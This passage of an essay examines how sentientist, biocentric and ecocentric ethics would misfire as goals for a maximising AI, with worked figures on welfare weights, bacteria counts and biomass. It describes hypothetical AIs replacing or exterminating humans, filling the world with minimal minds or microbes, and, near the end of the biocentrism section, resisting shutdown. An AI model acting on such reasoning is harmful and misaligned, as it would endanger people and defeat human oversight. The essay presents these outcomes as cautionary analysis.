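The AI switches policies at a weight of about 8 billionths. No experiment could tell a weight of 7 billionths from one of 9, and current methods can't even reliably establish where a shrimp's weight falls between 0 and 1. The AI could still choose the arthropods if it were almost sure that they feel nothing. Suppose it thinks there is a 99% chance that they feel nothing and a 1% chance that each has a thousandth of the human range. The expected weight is then one hundred-thousandth, which is more than 1,000 times the weight at which the AI switches to favoring them.

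It is also uncertain whether springtails' lives are good or bad for them overall. Most die young, but nobody knows how much they suffer when they die, or whether they suffer at all, so the AI could not tell whether to breed more of them or get rid of them.

In *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, Grilo (2025) applied this reasoning to the world's roughly 10³⁰ bacteria by extending Rethink Priorities' assumptions. Even with a chance of sentience below 0.5%, the most that bacteria could gain in a year was nearly five quadrillion (5 × 10¹⁵) times the most that humans could. Grilo thinks the true weights are much smaller than these assumptions imply, but still expects effects on microorganisms to dominate. He suspects that their lives are bad on balance, so he recommends more farmland, which he expects to hold fewer of them. He puts the chance that this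 would do good at only about 50%.

Fischer, who led the welfare range project, replied that the models were never meant for such cases. His team built them to help with practical questions, such as how much laying hens matter compared with carp, and is wary of using them where sentience is extremely improbable, though he admits he has no precise cutoff for that. This is a reasonable way for a researcher to use a model, but it relies on Fischer's judgement because the formula has no cutoff. An AI that maximised the formula would extend it to bacteria unless someone added a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff could matter more than everything the project measured.

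### What a welfare maximiser would build

A capable AI could also create new creatures, and mass-produce whichever ones yield the most welfare for the resources used. Rethink Priorities' median estimate of a bee's capacity for welfare at any moment is 0.071 of a human's. About 700,000 bees weigh as much as a 70 kg person, so together they would have nearly 50,000 times that person's capacity. Small animals use more energy per gram, which narrows the gap but does not close it. Rethink Priorities did not intend its figures to be used this way, but an AI maximising welfare would look for such efficient sources of it. It would probably move on from bees to designed minds, which could feel contentment without having wings, a stomach or any other thoughts.

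The minds don't need to be very happy for their total welfare to be large. The British philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in 1984 that any population of flourishing people has less total welfare than some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. He called this the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people at a welfare level of 80 produce a total of 800 billion, while 100 trillion beings at a level of 0.01 produce a trillion. Which population an AI would create depends on the resources each kind of life requires, which its designers may not know in advance.

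Robert Nozick described an opposite danger in 1974. A "utility monster" is a being that gains so much more from resources than others lose by giving them up that a utilitarian should give it nearly everything. Diminishing returns weaken this effect but do not remove it. Suppose a person gets √*x* units of welfare from *x* units of resources, and the monster gets ten times as much from the same amount. If they share 100 units, total welfare is highest when the monster gets about 99 and the person gets about one. A single digital mind with very intense pleasures could be such a monster, and so could a thousand easily made copies of an ordinary digital mind, taken together.

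Both kinds of new being would need resources that existing beings use, which is why Regan's cup analogy matters. Suppose an AI could replace a person with a being that has 1% more welfare per year, and that the fear and disruption of the change would destroy as much welfare as five years of a good life contain. The extra welfare would make up for that loss after 500 years. Most human planners would never look so far ahead, but the loss would be trivial to an AI planning for the next million years. Singer has argued that killing an animal with no sense of its future can be acceptable if another equally happy one takes its place. He resists extending this to persons, because they have plans and wish to go on living. But an optimiser that counted those wishes would still be adding them to the sum, and satisfying enough new wishes could outweigh them.

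Someone alarmed by mass-produced happiness might tell the AI to minimise suffering instead. In 1945 Karl Popper recommended that public policy aim at reducing avoidable suffering rather than maximising happiness. The philosopher R. N. Smart replied in 1958 by imagining a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone will suffer at some point, if only from toothache, so a ruler who cares only about minimising suffering ought to use the weapon.

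Including animals makes Smart's objection stronger, because killing all sentient beings would end far more suffering than killing only humans. To keep suffering at zero, the AI would also have to prevent sentient life from evolving again, on Earth or anywhere else it could reach. One reply is that killing people should count as harm because it frustrates their wish to live. But if the AI added up all frustrated wishes, those of future generations would outweigh this one-time harm. If happiness also counts, a universe without sentient beings is no longer the ideal, but the AI would again have reason to replace everyone with beings who are happy and never suffer.

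Popper was writing about governments, which cannot painlessly end all life and have little reason to ask whether they should. The principle does much less damage when those who follow it can only reduce suffering by ordinary means, such as building hospitals.

### Three attempts to block these outcomes

Rights forbid some of this directly. If each subject-of-a-life has a right not to be killed for others' benefit, the AI may not replace people with happier beings or carry out the painless extinction Smart described. The AI must treat these rights as limits on its own actions, however, because an AI that tried to minimise violations would kill one innocent being to prevent two other killings.

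Rights used as limits don't stop an AI from filling an uninhabited planet with minimal minds, since nobody there has a claim that it would violate. They also don't specify how much risk is acceptable. Every lorry has some chance of hitting a deer, so a right that allowed no risk would stop all road freight, and allowing any risk means setting a numerical threshold. Regan's criterion also leaves the insect problem unsolved, because someone still has to decide whether a bee has enough memory and desire to be a subject-of-a-life.

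Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On this view, a mind the AI never creates loses nothing, so the AI has no reason to mass-produce minds. Replacing existing beings is wrong too, because they lose out by dying and their successors' happiness doesn't compensate for that.

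A goal that counts only benefits to particular individuals works well for people alive now and badly for short-lived animals. Farms typically slaughter broiler chickens at about six weeks and laying hens at about 18 months. Almost any reform that takes ten years to arrive will change which eggs hatch, so the hens that live under it will not be the ones that would otherwise have suffered. The reform is better for none of them, and an AI with this goal would have no reason to bring it about. Some defenders therefore count the misery of possible future beings but not their happiness. This makes the reform worthwhile because it prevents miserable lives. But the AI would then spare everyone now alive and prevent all future births, because some future lives will be miserable and no number of happy ones can make up for them.

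The remaining option is to limit when harms can be added up. T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician receiving painful electric shocks in a television station while millions watch a football match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast, and Scanlon thought the station should rescue him however many people are watching. Some philosophers generalise this by letting numbers count only between harms of roughly similar size. Even 10¹⁹ arthropods, each with a billionth of a human's capacity for suffering, could then never outweigh one person. Regan reached a similar conclusion about four people and a dog in a lifeboat with room for only four. He would throw the dog overboard, and would do the same with a million dogs, because he thought death harms a person more than a dog.

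A rule like this excludes the many tiny claims, but it doesn't give an AI a consistent ranking. Suppose an AI can spare only one group from a day of the worst pain its members can feel. Suppose also that smaller harms count against larger ones only if they are at least a tenth as large, and use Rethink Priorities' medians of 0.515 for pigs and 0.089 for carp.

- Three pigs outweigh one human, because 3 × 0.515 is more than 1 and a pig's pain is large enough to count.
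- Twenty carp outweigh three pigs, because 20 × 0.089 is more than 3 × 0.515 and a carp's pain is more than a tenth of a pig's.
- One human outweighs twenty carp, because a carp's pain is less than a tenth of a human's and doesn't count.

If all three groups are in danger, the AI has no best choice. A person would still find some way to act, but a maximiser needs a ranking. The rule also depends on the same weights that were impossible to measure. The interval for shrimps runs from 0 to 1.149, so their weight could fall on either side of any plausible threshold.

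Both replies work by forbidding certain trade-offs. Rights protect existing beings from a capable AI, and limits on aggregation keep doubtful claims about mites from outweighing everything else. But the problem returns when the AI treats what they protect as another total to maximize.

### How much should designers decide?

If nobody can write the goal down correctly, perhaps designers should specify less of it. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, a 2026 essay published by the animal protection organisation Anima International, considers this question and arranges possible targets on a scale from broad principles to specific outcomes. Compassion and fairness are at the broad end. The next target is to reduce suffering and increase happiness in all sentient minds, whatever they are made of. A more specific target is to maximise wellbeing under stated exchange rates, for example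 by treating one minute of excruciating pain as being as bad as 100 hours of annoying pain. The most specific targets are outcomes such as replacing all animal farming with cultivated meat, or using gene drives to abolish suffering in wild animals.

The author is 99.9% confident that an AI should treat sentient beings with compassion, and 98% confident that it should treat animals as sentient and use the best evidence about their welfare ranges. Confidence falls to 85% for reducing suffering and increasing happiness, because autonomy or something else might matter more, and to 70% for abolishing the slaughter of animals for food, clothing and research. The author is 55% confident that welfare ranges rise less than proportionally with the number of neurons, and gives a 10% chance that hens in battery cages have lives worth living.

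Ideally an AI would learn these beliefs together with the confidence percentages. According to the essay, current training can't do this. It can teach a model to say it is 98% confident, but the model may not act accordingly, and in practice training tends to either teach a principle or not.

How much to specify also depends on whether intelligence improves moral judgement. If every sufficiently intelligent agent would reach the same moral truth, locking in today's conclusions could do enormous harm. Otherwise, a more intelligent AI might not be kinder. The author doubts that intelligence leads to compassion, noting that many brilliant people who believe in fairness give animals almost no weight. But the author would gladly leave detailed questions, such as how pigs compare with shrimps, to a superintelligence that already had the right basic values.

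The essay therefore looks for "minimum viable values", the smallest set that would make the future reliably good for animals. One candidate is compassion and fairness toward every entity capable of suffering or autonomy, whatever it is made of. This short list is practical because AI companies are likely to teach compassion and fairness anyway, and advocates for animals and for digital minds could both support extending them to all such entities. It also avoids building in relative weights for different beings' interests that later research might overturn.

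The list is less helpful against the outcomes described above. Smart's ruler could sincerely claim to be acting from compassion, and a fair AI might still divide its resources among a trillion copied minds and leave very little for anyone else. Some of the questions the author would leave to the AI are partly factual, such as how neurons relate to feeling, but how much happiness makes up for an hour of agony is a question of value. On the author's own view, a more intelligent AI may not answer it better. The author accepts that nobody knows whether an AI trained on easy cases would handle the hard ones well, and wants research on this to be a priority.

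The essay assumes that humans will eventually stop taking part in such decisions because their involvement only makes the decisions worse. One reader objected that an AI may become much better at predicting consequences without gaining the authority to choose the aims. The author replied that people will probably get so used to deferring to AI that they stop noticing which decisions they should keep for themselves, but conceded that treating this as settled might be "giving up too easily".

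## Could an AI respect every living thing?

Sentientism gives most living things, such as an ancient oak, no moral standing of their own. Biocentrism gives moral standing to all of them, and VanDeVeer observed in *Interspecific Justice and Intrinsic Value* (1995) that every other environmental ethic denies it to the overwhelming majority of organisms.

### From reverence to respect

The theologian and doctor Albert Schweitzer called his ethic "reverence for life". In *Civilization and Ethics* (1923), he started from the thought that he was a life with a will to live, surrounded by other lives with the same will. A good person, he wrote, doesn't needlessly tear a leaf from a tree and takes care not to step on insects. Schweitzer knew that nobody can live without killing. A farmer may mow a thousand flowers to feed his cows, but he shouldn't knock the head off one more flower for fun on the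 way home. Schweitzer gave no general rule for telling necessary killing from needless killing, and thought each person has to decide case by case and take responsibility for the harm. A developer might train an AI to share this attitude, but nobody could use it to rank outcomes.

In "On Being Morally Considerable" (1978), reprinted in Attfield's *The Ethics of the Environment* (2008), the philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster argued that all living things count morally. Animals evolved the ability to feel because it helps them avoid threats to their lives, and he thought it odd to hold that this ability matters but the life it protects doesn't. The argument isn't decisive, since eyes also evolved to aid survival and people still value seeing for its own sake. Goodpaster treated how much a living thing counts as a separate question, which his argument doesn't answer. An AI that has to choose between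 a tree and a person needs an answer to both questions.

Paul Taylor published the fullest biocentric theory in a 1981 article and his 1986 book *Respect for Nature*. He calls each organism a "teleological center of life", a unified system whose activities are directed toward its own preservation and well-being. In Taylor's theory, an organism's good is the full development of its biological powers through the normal life cycle of its species, so a bulldozer that crushes a tree's roots harms the tree.

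In the article Attfield reprints, Taylor admits that someone could grant all this and still deny, without contradiction, that a tree has any worth. To support the claim that it does, he describes an outlook in which humans belong to the community of life on the same terms as other species, all living things depend on one another, each organism pursues its own good, and the belief in human superiority is a prejudice. He argues that a person does mathematics better than a monkey, but the monkey climbs better, and mathematics seems the greater achievement only by human standards. He compares the belief that humans have more worth simply because they are human to the old belief that aristocrats have more worth by birth.

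However, rejecting the ranking isn't enough to justify equal respect. Someone could agree that mathematics is good only for people and climbing only for monkeys, and still see no reason to care about ferns. Taylor claims that clear-minded, unbiased and well-informed people would find the outlook acceptable, but he doesn't claim to prove it.

### Four duties and five priority principles

Taylor's book derives four duties from respect for nature. Non-maleficence forbids harming organisms. Non-interference forbids restricting their freedom or managing wild nature, even with good intentions. Fidelity forbids betraying a wild animal's trust, as hunters do with decoys and anglers with bait. Restitutive justice requires people to make amends for harm they have done. Stronger reasons can override any of the four, but non-maleficence is the most basic.

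People have to harm other organisms to live, so Taylor adds five principles for settling conflicts: self-defence, proportionality, minimum wrong, distributive justice and restitutive justice. Howie's *Human-Centered or Ecocentric Environmental Ethics?* lists all of them except distributive justice. The examples below come mostly from the course notes *Priority Principles (and Duties) of Taylor's Biocentric Egalitarian Individualism*.

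| Principle | When it applies | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | An organism threatens someone's life or basic health | People may kill it if they tried to avoid the conflict and use the least harmful method |
| Proportionality | Someone wants to exploit organisms for a minor purpose, such as ivory piano keys | The organisms' basic interests win |
| Minimum wrong | A human project is important but not essential, and compatible with respect for nature, such as a library | People may build it in the way that wrongs the fewest organisms |
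| Distributive justice | Humans and harmless organisms both need the same resource | Each gets a fair share, so some water stays in the river |
| Restitutive justice | People have harmed organisms under one of the two previous principles | They compensate in proportion, for example by protecting habitat for good |

These principles lead Taylor to an unusual argument for vegetarianism. He says that growing crops for people takes much less land than growing crops for cattle, so it leaves more land for other species. He can't object to eating cows on the grounds that they matter more than cabbages.

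The philosopher James Sterba proposes a blunter rule for food and shelter, the Principle of Human Preservation. It allows people to do whatever is necessary to meet basic human needs, even if that means attacking the basic needs of animals and plants. He notes that human ethics has no strict equivalent, since a starving person may not normally kill a neighbour for food. Sterba's rule would be easier for an AI to follow than a rule about fair shares, but someone would still have to define basic needs, and Sterba himself says the means of meeting them vary widely between societies.

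### What counts as one organism?

Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah, has about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. It could count as one organism or as 47,000. An AI that gives every organism equal weight would value the grove as much as one person if it used the first count, and as much as a town of people if it used the second.

Taylor's definition doesn't settle such cases, because systems inside other systems also pursue goals. A human body contains about 30 trillion human cells, each of which takes in food, repairs itself and responds to damage. A biocentrist can say that these cells have no separate good because they serve the body, but cancer cells multiply at the body's expense. One dog cancer has spread through mating for thousands of years, long outliving the dog in which it began, and biologists often describe it as a parasite. If its cells are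 now organisms, it is hard to say when they stopped being parts of a dog. Viruses are a larger problem, because they outnumber bacteria by perhaps ten to one and cannot reproduce without a host. Peped's *Ethical Theories and the Environment* includes micro-organisms among the things Taylor wants people to respect, but doesn't mention viruses.

An organism's good is easier to describe, at least for familiar species. A gardener can tell a healthy rose from a sick one without knowing what it is like to be a rose, so biocentrism avoids much of the guesswork about feeling that sentientism requires. But biocentrism runs into trouble when an AI can create new species. If a creature flourishes by completing its normal life cycle, an engineer could design a microbe with a life cycle so simple that the microbe almost always completes it. Taylor limited his theory to wild organisms in natural ecosystems,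 which would rule this microbe out. But he also wrote that organisms bred and controlled by humans have a good in the same sense, so excluding the microbe from his theory doesn't imply that it can't flourish.

### Adding up life

Suppose an AI gives every organism equal worth, scores how well each is doing from 0 to 1, and maximises the total. William Whitman and colleagues estimated in 1998 that Earth has 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar single-celled organisms. Hans-Curt Flemming and Stefan Wuertz put the number nearer 10³⁰ in 2019. By the lower estimate, there are more than 10²⁰ microbes for each of the 8.2 billion people alive. Scoring the microbes more carefully wouldn't stop them from outweighing humanity, because even if every human scored 1, the microbes would have to average less than 10⁻²⁰ for humanity to count for more.

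In this total, people count mainly for the bacteria they carry. A typical adult would count as one organism plus about 38 trillion bacteria. A gram of fertile soil contains around a billion bacteria, so about 38 kg of soil would count as much as the person and everything living inside them. If all humans died along with their bacteria, the AI could make up for the loss by increasing the world's microbes by about one part in three million.

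An AI that wanted the highest count of living things would also break down large organisms and use their material to make the smallest cells that could stay healthy. A small ocean bacterium contains about 10⁻¹⁴ grams of carbon, so the carbon in an average human body, about 8 kg, is enough for some 800 quadrillion of them.

Ecologists often compare kinds of life by the carbon they contain, so that bacteria don't dominate the comparison just because they are small and numerous. In *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (2018), Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants contain about 450 billion tonnes, bacteria 70 billion and all animals 2 billion. Humans contain 0.06 billion tonnes, or 0.01% of the total.

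An AI that maximised living carbon would therefore favour plants. Increasing plant mass by one part in 7,500 would replace the carbon in every human body, and removing people would increase plant mass by far more than that. Karl-Heinz Erb and colleagues estimated in 2018 that without human land use, vegetation today would hold about 916 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly double the actual amount. The gain would be more than 7,000 times the carbon in all human bodies, so the AI would have a strong reason to end farming and logging.

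Neither total measures what Taylor values. Much of the carbon in a forest is in tree trunks, which are largely dead wood, and a trunk twice as heavy isn't twice as healthy. A biocentrist can therefore reject carbon as a poor proxy. The count is harder to reject, because if all living things have equal worth, adding up their worth amounts to counting them.

### Equal or graded worth

Gene Spitler objected that biocentrism makes killing insects and wildflowers as bad as killing people, and Taylor replied to him in 1983. Louis Lombardi, a more sympathetic critic, suggested that organisms with more kinds of capacity have more worth, which would put people above animals and animals above plants. Taylor answered in *Are Humans Superior to Animals and Plants?* that Lombardi had shown how someone could believe this but had given no reason to think it true.

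Most people would want an AI to accept Lombardi's ranking anyway, but the weights are hard to choose. For the world's microbes to count for less in total than its people, each microbe needs a weight below about 8 × 10⁻²¹. At that weight, killing a trillion bacteria with bleach is as bad as a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing one person. This gives each bacterium almost no worth, though the result sounds sensible. Trees are a better test because many people think a single tree matters. Thomas Crowther and colleagues estimated in 2015 that there are about 3 trillion trees, or some 370 per person. If a tree has a hundredth of a person's worth, the world's trees together count for more than three times as much as humanity.

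Gary Varner, whose essay Attfield also reprints, ranks kinds of interest instead. He holds that the death of a being with desires is generally worse than the death of one without. If a designer made this ranking absolute, no number of trees could outweigh a person. But nearly everything an AI does affects somebody's desires at least slightly, so the interests of trees would hardly ever change its decisions. They would matter in a case like Routley's last man, if he had little desire to kill the trees.

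Attfield combines graded worth with consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. Carter (2005), in *Inegalitarian Biocentric Consequentialism*, considers this theory impressive but seriously flawed, and proposes weighing several kinds of value against one another. Any graded total has another weakness if an AI maximises it. If people have enough extra weight that microbes cannot outweigh them, the AI may get a higher total by turning forests into housing and keeping only the organisms that people need. It would then fill the planet with people, which is not what a biocentrist wants.

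### Why Taylor doesn't tell anyone to maximise life

Carter places Taylor in the tradition of Kant, who held that people must never treat a person merely as a means. This respect doesn't require producing as many people as possible. Likewise, someone who respects bacteria has no duty to fill the oceans with them, because a bacterium that never exists has no good to protect. Taylor also keeps the duties people owe one another, so someone who respects nature still may not kill humans to make room for plants.

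The 1981 article is less clear about this than the book. It describes respect for nature partly as a disposition to promote the good of organisms as an end in itself, and leaves open whether the resulting duties depend on consequences. Taylor also writes that the community of life would in all probability be better off if humans died out, and imagines it greeting the event with "Good riddance!" He uses the thought to deflate human self-importance, but an AI that maximised the good of the community of life and shared his view of the facts would have a reason to cause human extinction.

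Taylor's four duties limit what an agent may do. According to *Priority Principles (and Duties) of Taylor's Biocentric Egalitarian Individualism*, the duty of non-maleficence requires people to refrain from harm but not to provide help, and the duty of non-interference involves accepting that, in a sense, nothing goes wrong in wild nature. An AI with these duties would let a deer starve in a hard winter. This instruction is clear, but many sentientists would object to it.

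The principles also give reasonable advice about malaria. An AI asked to stop the disease is allowed to kill the parasite in self-defence on people's behalf. But it must choose the least harmful method that works, so it would prefer a good vaccine to wiping out whole mosquito species.

Building a road is harder, because under Taylor's principle of minimum wrong the AI must choose the route that wrongs the fewest organisms. Suppose one route would destroy 200 old oaks in thin soil, and the other would cross a treeless meadow with deep soil. Any human follower of Taylor would choose the meadow. But if bacteria count equally, 200 oaks matter no more than the bacteria in a fifth of a microgram of soil, so the AI would cut down the oaks to spare the larger number of bacteria in the meadow. Counting organisms was harmless for Taylor's human readers because they would never have thought to count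 bacteria.

A designer could exempt microbes, or tell the AI to consider only harms that a conscientious person would notice. Either change would help a good deal, but both require judging which organisms deserve attention, and Taylor's doctrine of equal worth was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

Non-interference also assumes that leaving things alone is possible. A hiker can stay on the path, but an AI that operates a river's dams determines how much water reaches the fish even if it leaves the gates as they are. It is also unclear what to do about damage that people have already caused. If settlers released rats on an island, killing the rats interferes with wild animals, but it may also be the restitution that people owe to the island's birds.

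Restitution is open-ended as well. According to the course notes, everyone in modern society has benefited from the destruction of other organisms, and so has a duty to support restoring wild land. A person might meet this duty with a yearly donation to a conservation charity. An AI that controlled a country's farmland might try to make full restitution at once. The notes also raise the question of whether individuals can receive restitution at all, since planting new trees does nothing for the dead ones. If restitution goes to other trees or to the species, the AI needs to know how much is adequate, and it must not treat restitution as permission to destroy whatever it can replace.

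Taylor's principles therefore work best for an agent with limited power and a good sense of proportion. They rule out the microbe-filled planet, and they give useful advice about the smaller decisions that people also face. But an AI that affects everything at once has to decide for itself how large a fair share or adequate compensation should be. If "fair" meant an equal share of land for each of the roughly 8.7 million species of animals, plants, fungi and other complex life, humanity would get about 17 square kilometres.

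### Corkscrews and computers

Critics of biocentrism usually argue that plants have no welfare because nothing matters to them. In his 2019 book *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, the philosopher John Basl grants that plants have a welfare but argues that biocentrism fails anyway. Dunnington's review of the book, which has the same title, sets out Basl's reasoning.

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its purpose, because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped. Similarly, weeds exist today because their ancestors survived and reproduced, so survival and reproduction are their ends. Whatever serves these ends is good for weeds, and weedkiller is bad for them. Basl thinks this is the only way to explain how something without feelings can have a good of its own.

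But people also select things for what they do. They kept making corkscrews with a spiral because the spiral pulls corks, so a corkscrew has a purpose, and rust is bad for it. Computers have purposes too. If having a good of one's own is enough for moral standing, people owe something to corkscrews. Basl concludes that it isn't enough, and that plants and corkscrews both have a welfare that nobody is obliged to consider.

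Training an AI system involves a kind of selection, since it keeps the changes that improve the system's score. If Basl is right that purposes come from selection, a language model has purposes, and things can go well or badly for it even if it feels nothing. A biocentric maximiser that counted such systems could stop making bacteria and instead make very simple programs, such as one whose only purpose is to print the letter A, which would flourish every time it ran.

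Taylor's defenders can reply that an organism's ends are its own, while a machine's ends belong to people. The course notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)* give the example of a car, whose need for oil is really its owner's need. Likewise, a guided missile pursues the army's goal. Basl answers that deliberate design makes a thing's purpose more evident. If being designed deprived a thing of its own good, trees would have no good of their own in a world where God made them for a purpose. People have also bred wheat and dairy cows for human ends, yet Taylor agrees that such organisms have a good of their own.

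Some programs weren't designed in detail by anyone. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a short program that copied itself, and let the copies mutate and compete for computer memory and processing time in a system called Tierra. Shorter programs evolved that, like parasites, used their neighbours' copying instructions to reproduce. Nobody chose these programs for a purpose, so the reply about borrowed goals doesn't clearly exclude them.

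Taylor could instead rely on his claim that worth belongs to members of Earth's community of life. This excludes corkscrews and Ray's programs, but it would also exclude an organism from another planet, even one that closely resembled an oak. A rule that gives worth only to those with the right ancestors looks similar to the aristocratic privilege that Taylor condemned.

Another reply is that purposes don't depend on history. On the organisational account, a part has a function if it helps maintain the system that maintains it. A heart qualifies because pumping blood keeps the body alive, and the body keeps the heart alive. A corkscrew doesn't qualify, because pulling corks does nothing to keep it in existence. In *Nothing good will come from giving up on aetiological accounts of teleology*, Basl defends the historical account against a challenge from the philosopher Sune Holm. Their debate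 concerns synthetic biology, which can produce organisms that are also artefacts. A microbe assembled in a laboratory has no ancestors that natural selection shaped as a whole, but it seems able to flourish or sicken like any other, and the organisational account explains why.

Dunnington adds two options. Biocentrists could base moral standing on something other than welfare, but they would then have to say what. Those who believe in God could hold that only things God selected for a purpose have a good that counts. This would exclude corkscrews, but an AI could not check which things God had selected.

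In 1981 Taylor left open whether self-regulating machines have a good of their own, and suggested that people may come to give moral consideration to machines that work as our brains do. Baum and Owe (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, invite environmental ethicists to assess the new situations that AI may create, and their field has long experience with the question of what has a good of its own. The organisational account probably excludes a chatbot, because answering questions does not maintain the computers it runs on. An AI agent that earned money to rent its own servers and repaired its own software would be much closer to qualifying. If designers told that agent to protect everything that maintains itself, it would have a moral reason to stop people from switching it off.

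## Could an AI protect ecosystems for their own sake?

Under Taylor's theory, the last ten plants of a rare orchid species have no more claim to protection than ten dandelions, because every plant has equal worth. Most conservationists think losing the orchids would be far worse, since it would end a species. Ecocentrists can explain this judgment because they value the species itself and the ecosystem it belongs to.

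### The good of the whole

Leopold came to this view partly through a mistake. As a young forester in the American Southwest, he shot wolves because he thought that fewer wolves meant more deer and that no wolves would mean a hunters' paradise. In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), which contains his land ethic, he describes how, as one state after another killed off its wolves, the deer multiplied, ate every bush and seedling they could reach, and starved. The number of deer had been a bad proxy for the health of the ecosystem.

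Leopold introduced his maxim about the integrity, stability and beauty of the biotic community by asking landowners to consider what is ethically and aesthetically right as well as what pays, so he may have meant it as advice rather than a complete moral theory. An AI that used it to rank outcomes would have to define integrity, stability and beauty, which can conflict. For example, a shallow lake can settle into a clear state full of water plants or a murky one full of algae. The murky state is sometimes so stable that it persists for years after the pollution that caused it has stopped. Restoring the lake would then serve integrity and beauty but disrupt a stable state.

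Stability also became harder to defend as ecologists learned how often fires, storms and floods remake healthy landscapes. In 1996 Callicott rewrote the maxim so that an action is right when it tends to disturb the biotic community "only at normal spatial and temporal scales". This is easier to measure, since one can compare the few hectares of forest that a storm may flatten with the thousands that a logging company clears. But ice sheets have repeatedly scraped Canada bare, so an AI would still need to know which period of the past counts as normal.

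The American philosopher Holmes Rolston III argued that species and ecosystems have different kinds of value. He saw a species as a lineage that has passed on and improved a way of living for perhaps millions of years. He called ending a species "superkilling" because it also prevents every later member from existing. He said ecosystems have systemic value because they produce the organisms and species that have value. He supported a plan to shoot about 2,000 feral goats on San Clemente Island, off California, to save three plant species, although this meant killing several goats for each surviving plant.

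Harley Cahen objected in 1988 that ecosystems have no good of their own. A forest may recover from a fire only because each tree, beetle and fungus pursues its own good, in which case the recovery is a by-product, not the forest's aim. Rolston could answer that an ecosystem doesn't need aims to have value, since producing life is enough. Even if he is right, a forest, unlike a rose, has no normal life cycle, so someone still has to choose which of its possible states the AI should preserve.

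### "Environmental fascism"

In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan saw a danger to individuals in Leopold's maxim. He imagined having to kill either a rare wildflower or a human, a member of a plentiful species. If the flower contributes more to the biotic community, the maxim seems to permit killing the human. Regan thought that such a view had no place for individual rights, and that people might fairly call it "environmental fascism".

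Callicott's early work had invited the charge. In a 1980 article he wrote that the preciousness of an individual deer, or of any other specimen, is inversely proportional to the population of its species. An AI that took this literally would value one of the last 82 members of a species as much as 100 million people. Callicott also suggested that there should perhaps be about twice as many humans as bears, which would mean a few million people.

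Callicott later rejected these conclusions. In essays from the late 1980s and the 1990s, he argued that the land ethic adds to people's older duties rather than replacing them. Someone who recognises a duty to the land still has duties to other people, just as someone who becomes a citizen of a country still has duties to her children. Callicott gave two rules for conflicts. Duties to older and closer communities, such as families and human society, come before duties to more distant ones. But duties that arise from stronger interests come before those that arise from weaker ones.

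He applied both rules to the old-growth forests of the Pacific Northwest, where loggers' jobs conflicted with the survival of the spotted owl. The first rule favours the loggers. The second favours the forest and the owls, because they would cease to exist, while the loggers could find other work. If the loggers' lives were at stake, their interest would be as strong as any and would take priority.

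This answers Regan's wildflower case, since a person's life is a vital interest and other people are closer to us than a flower is. It protects livelihoods much less, because an AI that followed the second rule could close every logging town as long as the residents survived. Callicott's reply is also hard to transfer to a machine. He based it on the idea, taken from David Hume and Charles Darwin, that moral feelings grew out of life in families and tribes. An AI has no family or tribe, so its designers would have to tell it which communities to treat as close. If they chose humanity, the first rule would protect people because of that choice and not because of Leopold's maxim.

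### A rule against harming the biosphere

Korecki wrote *Biospheric AI*, which he revised in 2025, with machines in mind from the start. He defines the biosphere as "the totality of all life on Earth", whose parts depend on one another and evolve together, and describes harm to it in four ways.

- Most generally, harming the biosphere means harming one of its parts.
- Since organisms constantly kill one another to live, he narrows this to breaking life's cycles and destroying large systems so badly that they can't regenerate.
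- More formally, harm is any significant reduction in the biosphere's "future possibilities of becoming".
- More simply, it is a reduction in the number of living beings that the biosphere's systems can support.

These definitions give different answers in easy cases. Felling one healthy oak is harm under the general definition but not under the narrower one. Draining a pond that holds the only population of a fish species ends that species' future evolution but hardly changes how many organisms the Earth can support. If only the number of living beings matters, an AI may replace a rainforest with a warm lagoon that supports more microbes. The definition based on cycles and regeneration would be the most useful to an engineer, who could ask, for example, whether a forest will grow back after a given harvest.

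Korecki offers two arguments for his minimal rule that AI should not harm the biosphere. The first is that AI should not harm humans, and harming the biosphere harms them. The second, which doesn't rely on human interests, is that if the biosphere has moral rights, it is wrong to harm it or treat it merely as a means.

Korecki thinks that harm is easier to recognise than flourishing, and that improving one part of a complex system can damage another, for instance when helping one species survive endangers its neighbours. He thinks any attempt to use AI to optimise the biosphere is misguided given our present understanding. He would rather use AI to learn about the biosphere, by decoding sperm whale clicks or studying exchanges between fungi and roots, while disturbing it as little as possible. He also suggests that language models could represent an ecosystem in court.

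A more speculative proposal is to make the AI depend on the biosphere. Korecki imagines a machine whose body works only while certain natural cycles continue, and which decomposes at the end of its life. He argues that it would have no incentive to destroy the biosphere. But dependence would only give it a reason to protect the parts of the biosphere it needs. Wheat farmers, for example, depend on soil and rain but not on bison, and they have rarely reintroduced them.

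Korecki admits that the argument from the biosphere's rights contains no ban on harming humans. He replies that people are part of the biosphere, but whether this protects them depends on the definition of harm. If harming any part counts, a ban on harming the biosphere protects every person, but it also protects every bacterium, so the AI can do almost nothing. If harm means breaking the biosphere's cycles, the ban protects no individual person, because the carbon and nitrogen cycles continue when someone dies. It may not even protect humanity, since those cycles ran for hundreds of millions of years before humans existed. If harm means losing future possibilities, human extinction would end some and create others, and the AI would have to weigh them against each other. If harm means reducing the number of living beings, human extinction may not count as harm, because the Earth could probably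 support more of them without us.

The analogy behind the reply has the same weakness. Korecki compares humans to the cells of an organ. When a body dies, its cells die too, which supports his claim that harming the biosphere harms humans. But his reply depends on the reverse claim, that harming humans harms the biosphere, and a body loses billions of cells a day without harm. Surgeons also remove tumours for the good of the body, and people who call humanity a cancer on the planet use the same analogy against humans.

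The obvious fix is to add a separate ban on harming humans, which Korecki's first argument already assumes. The AI would then have two limits on its actions, and in most cases it could obey both by declining to act. But like Taylor's duty of non-interference, this doesn't help an AI that already runs a dam and has to divide scarce water between a town and a wetland.

### Planetary stability for human benefit

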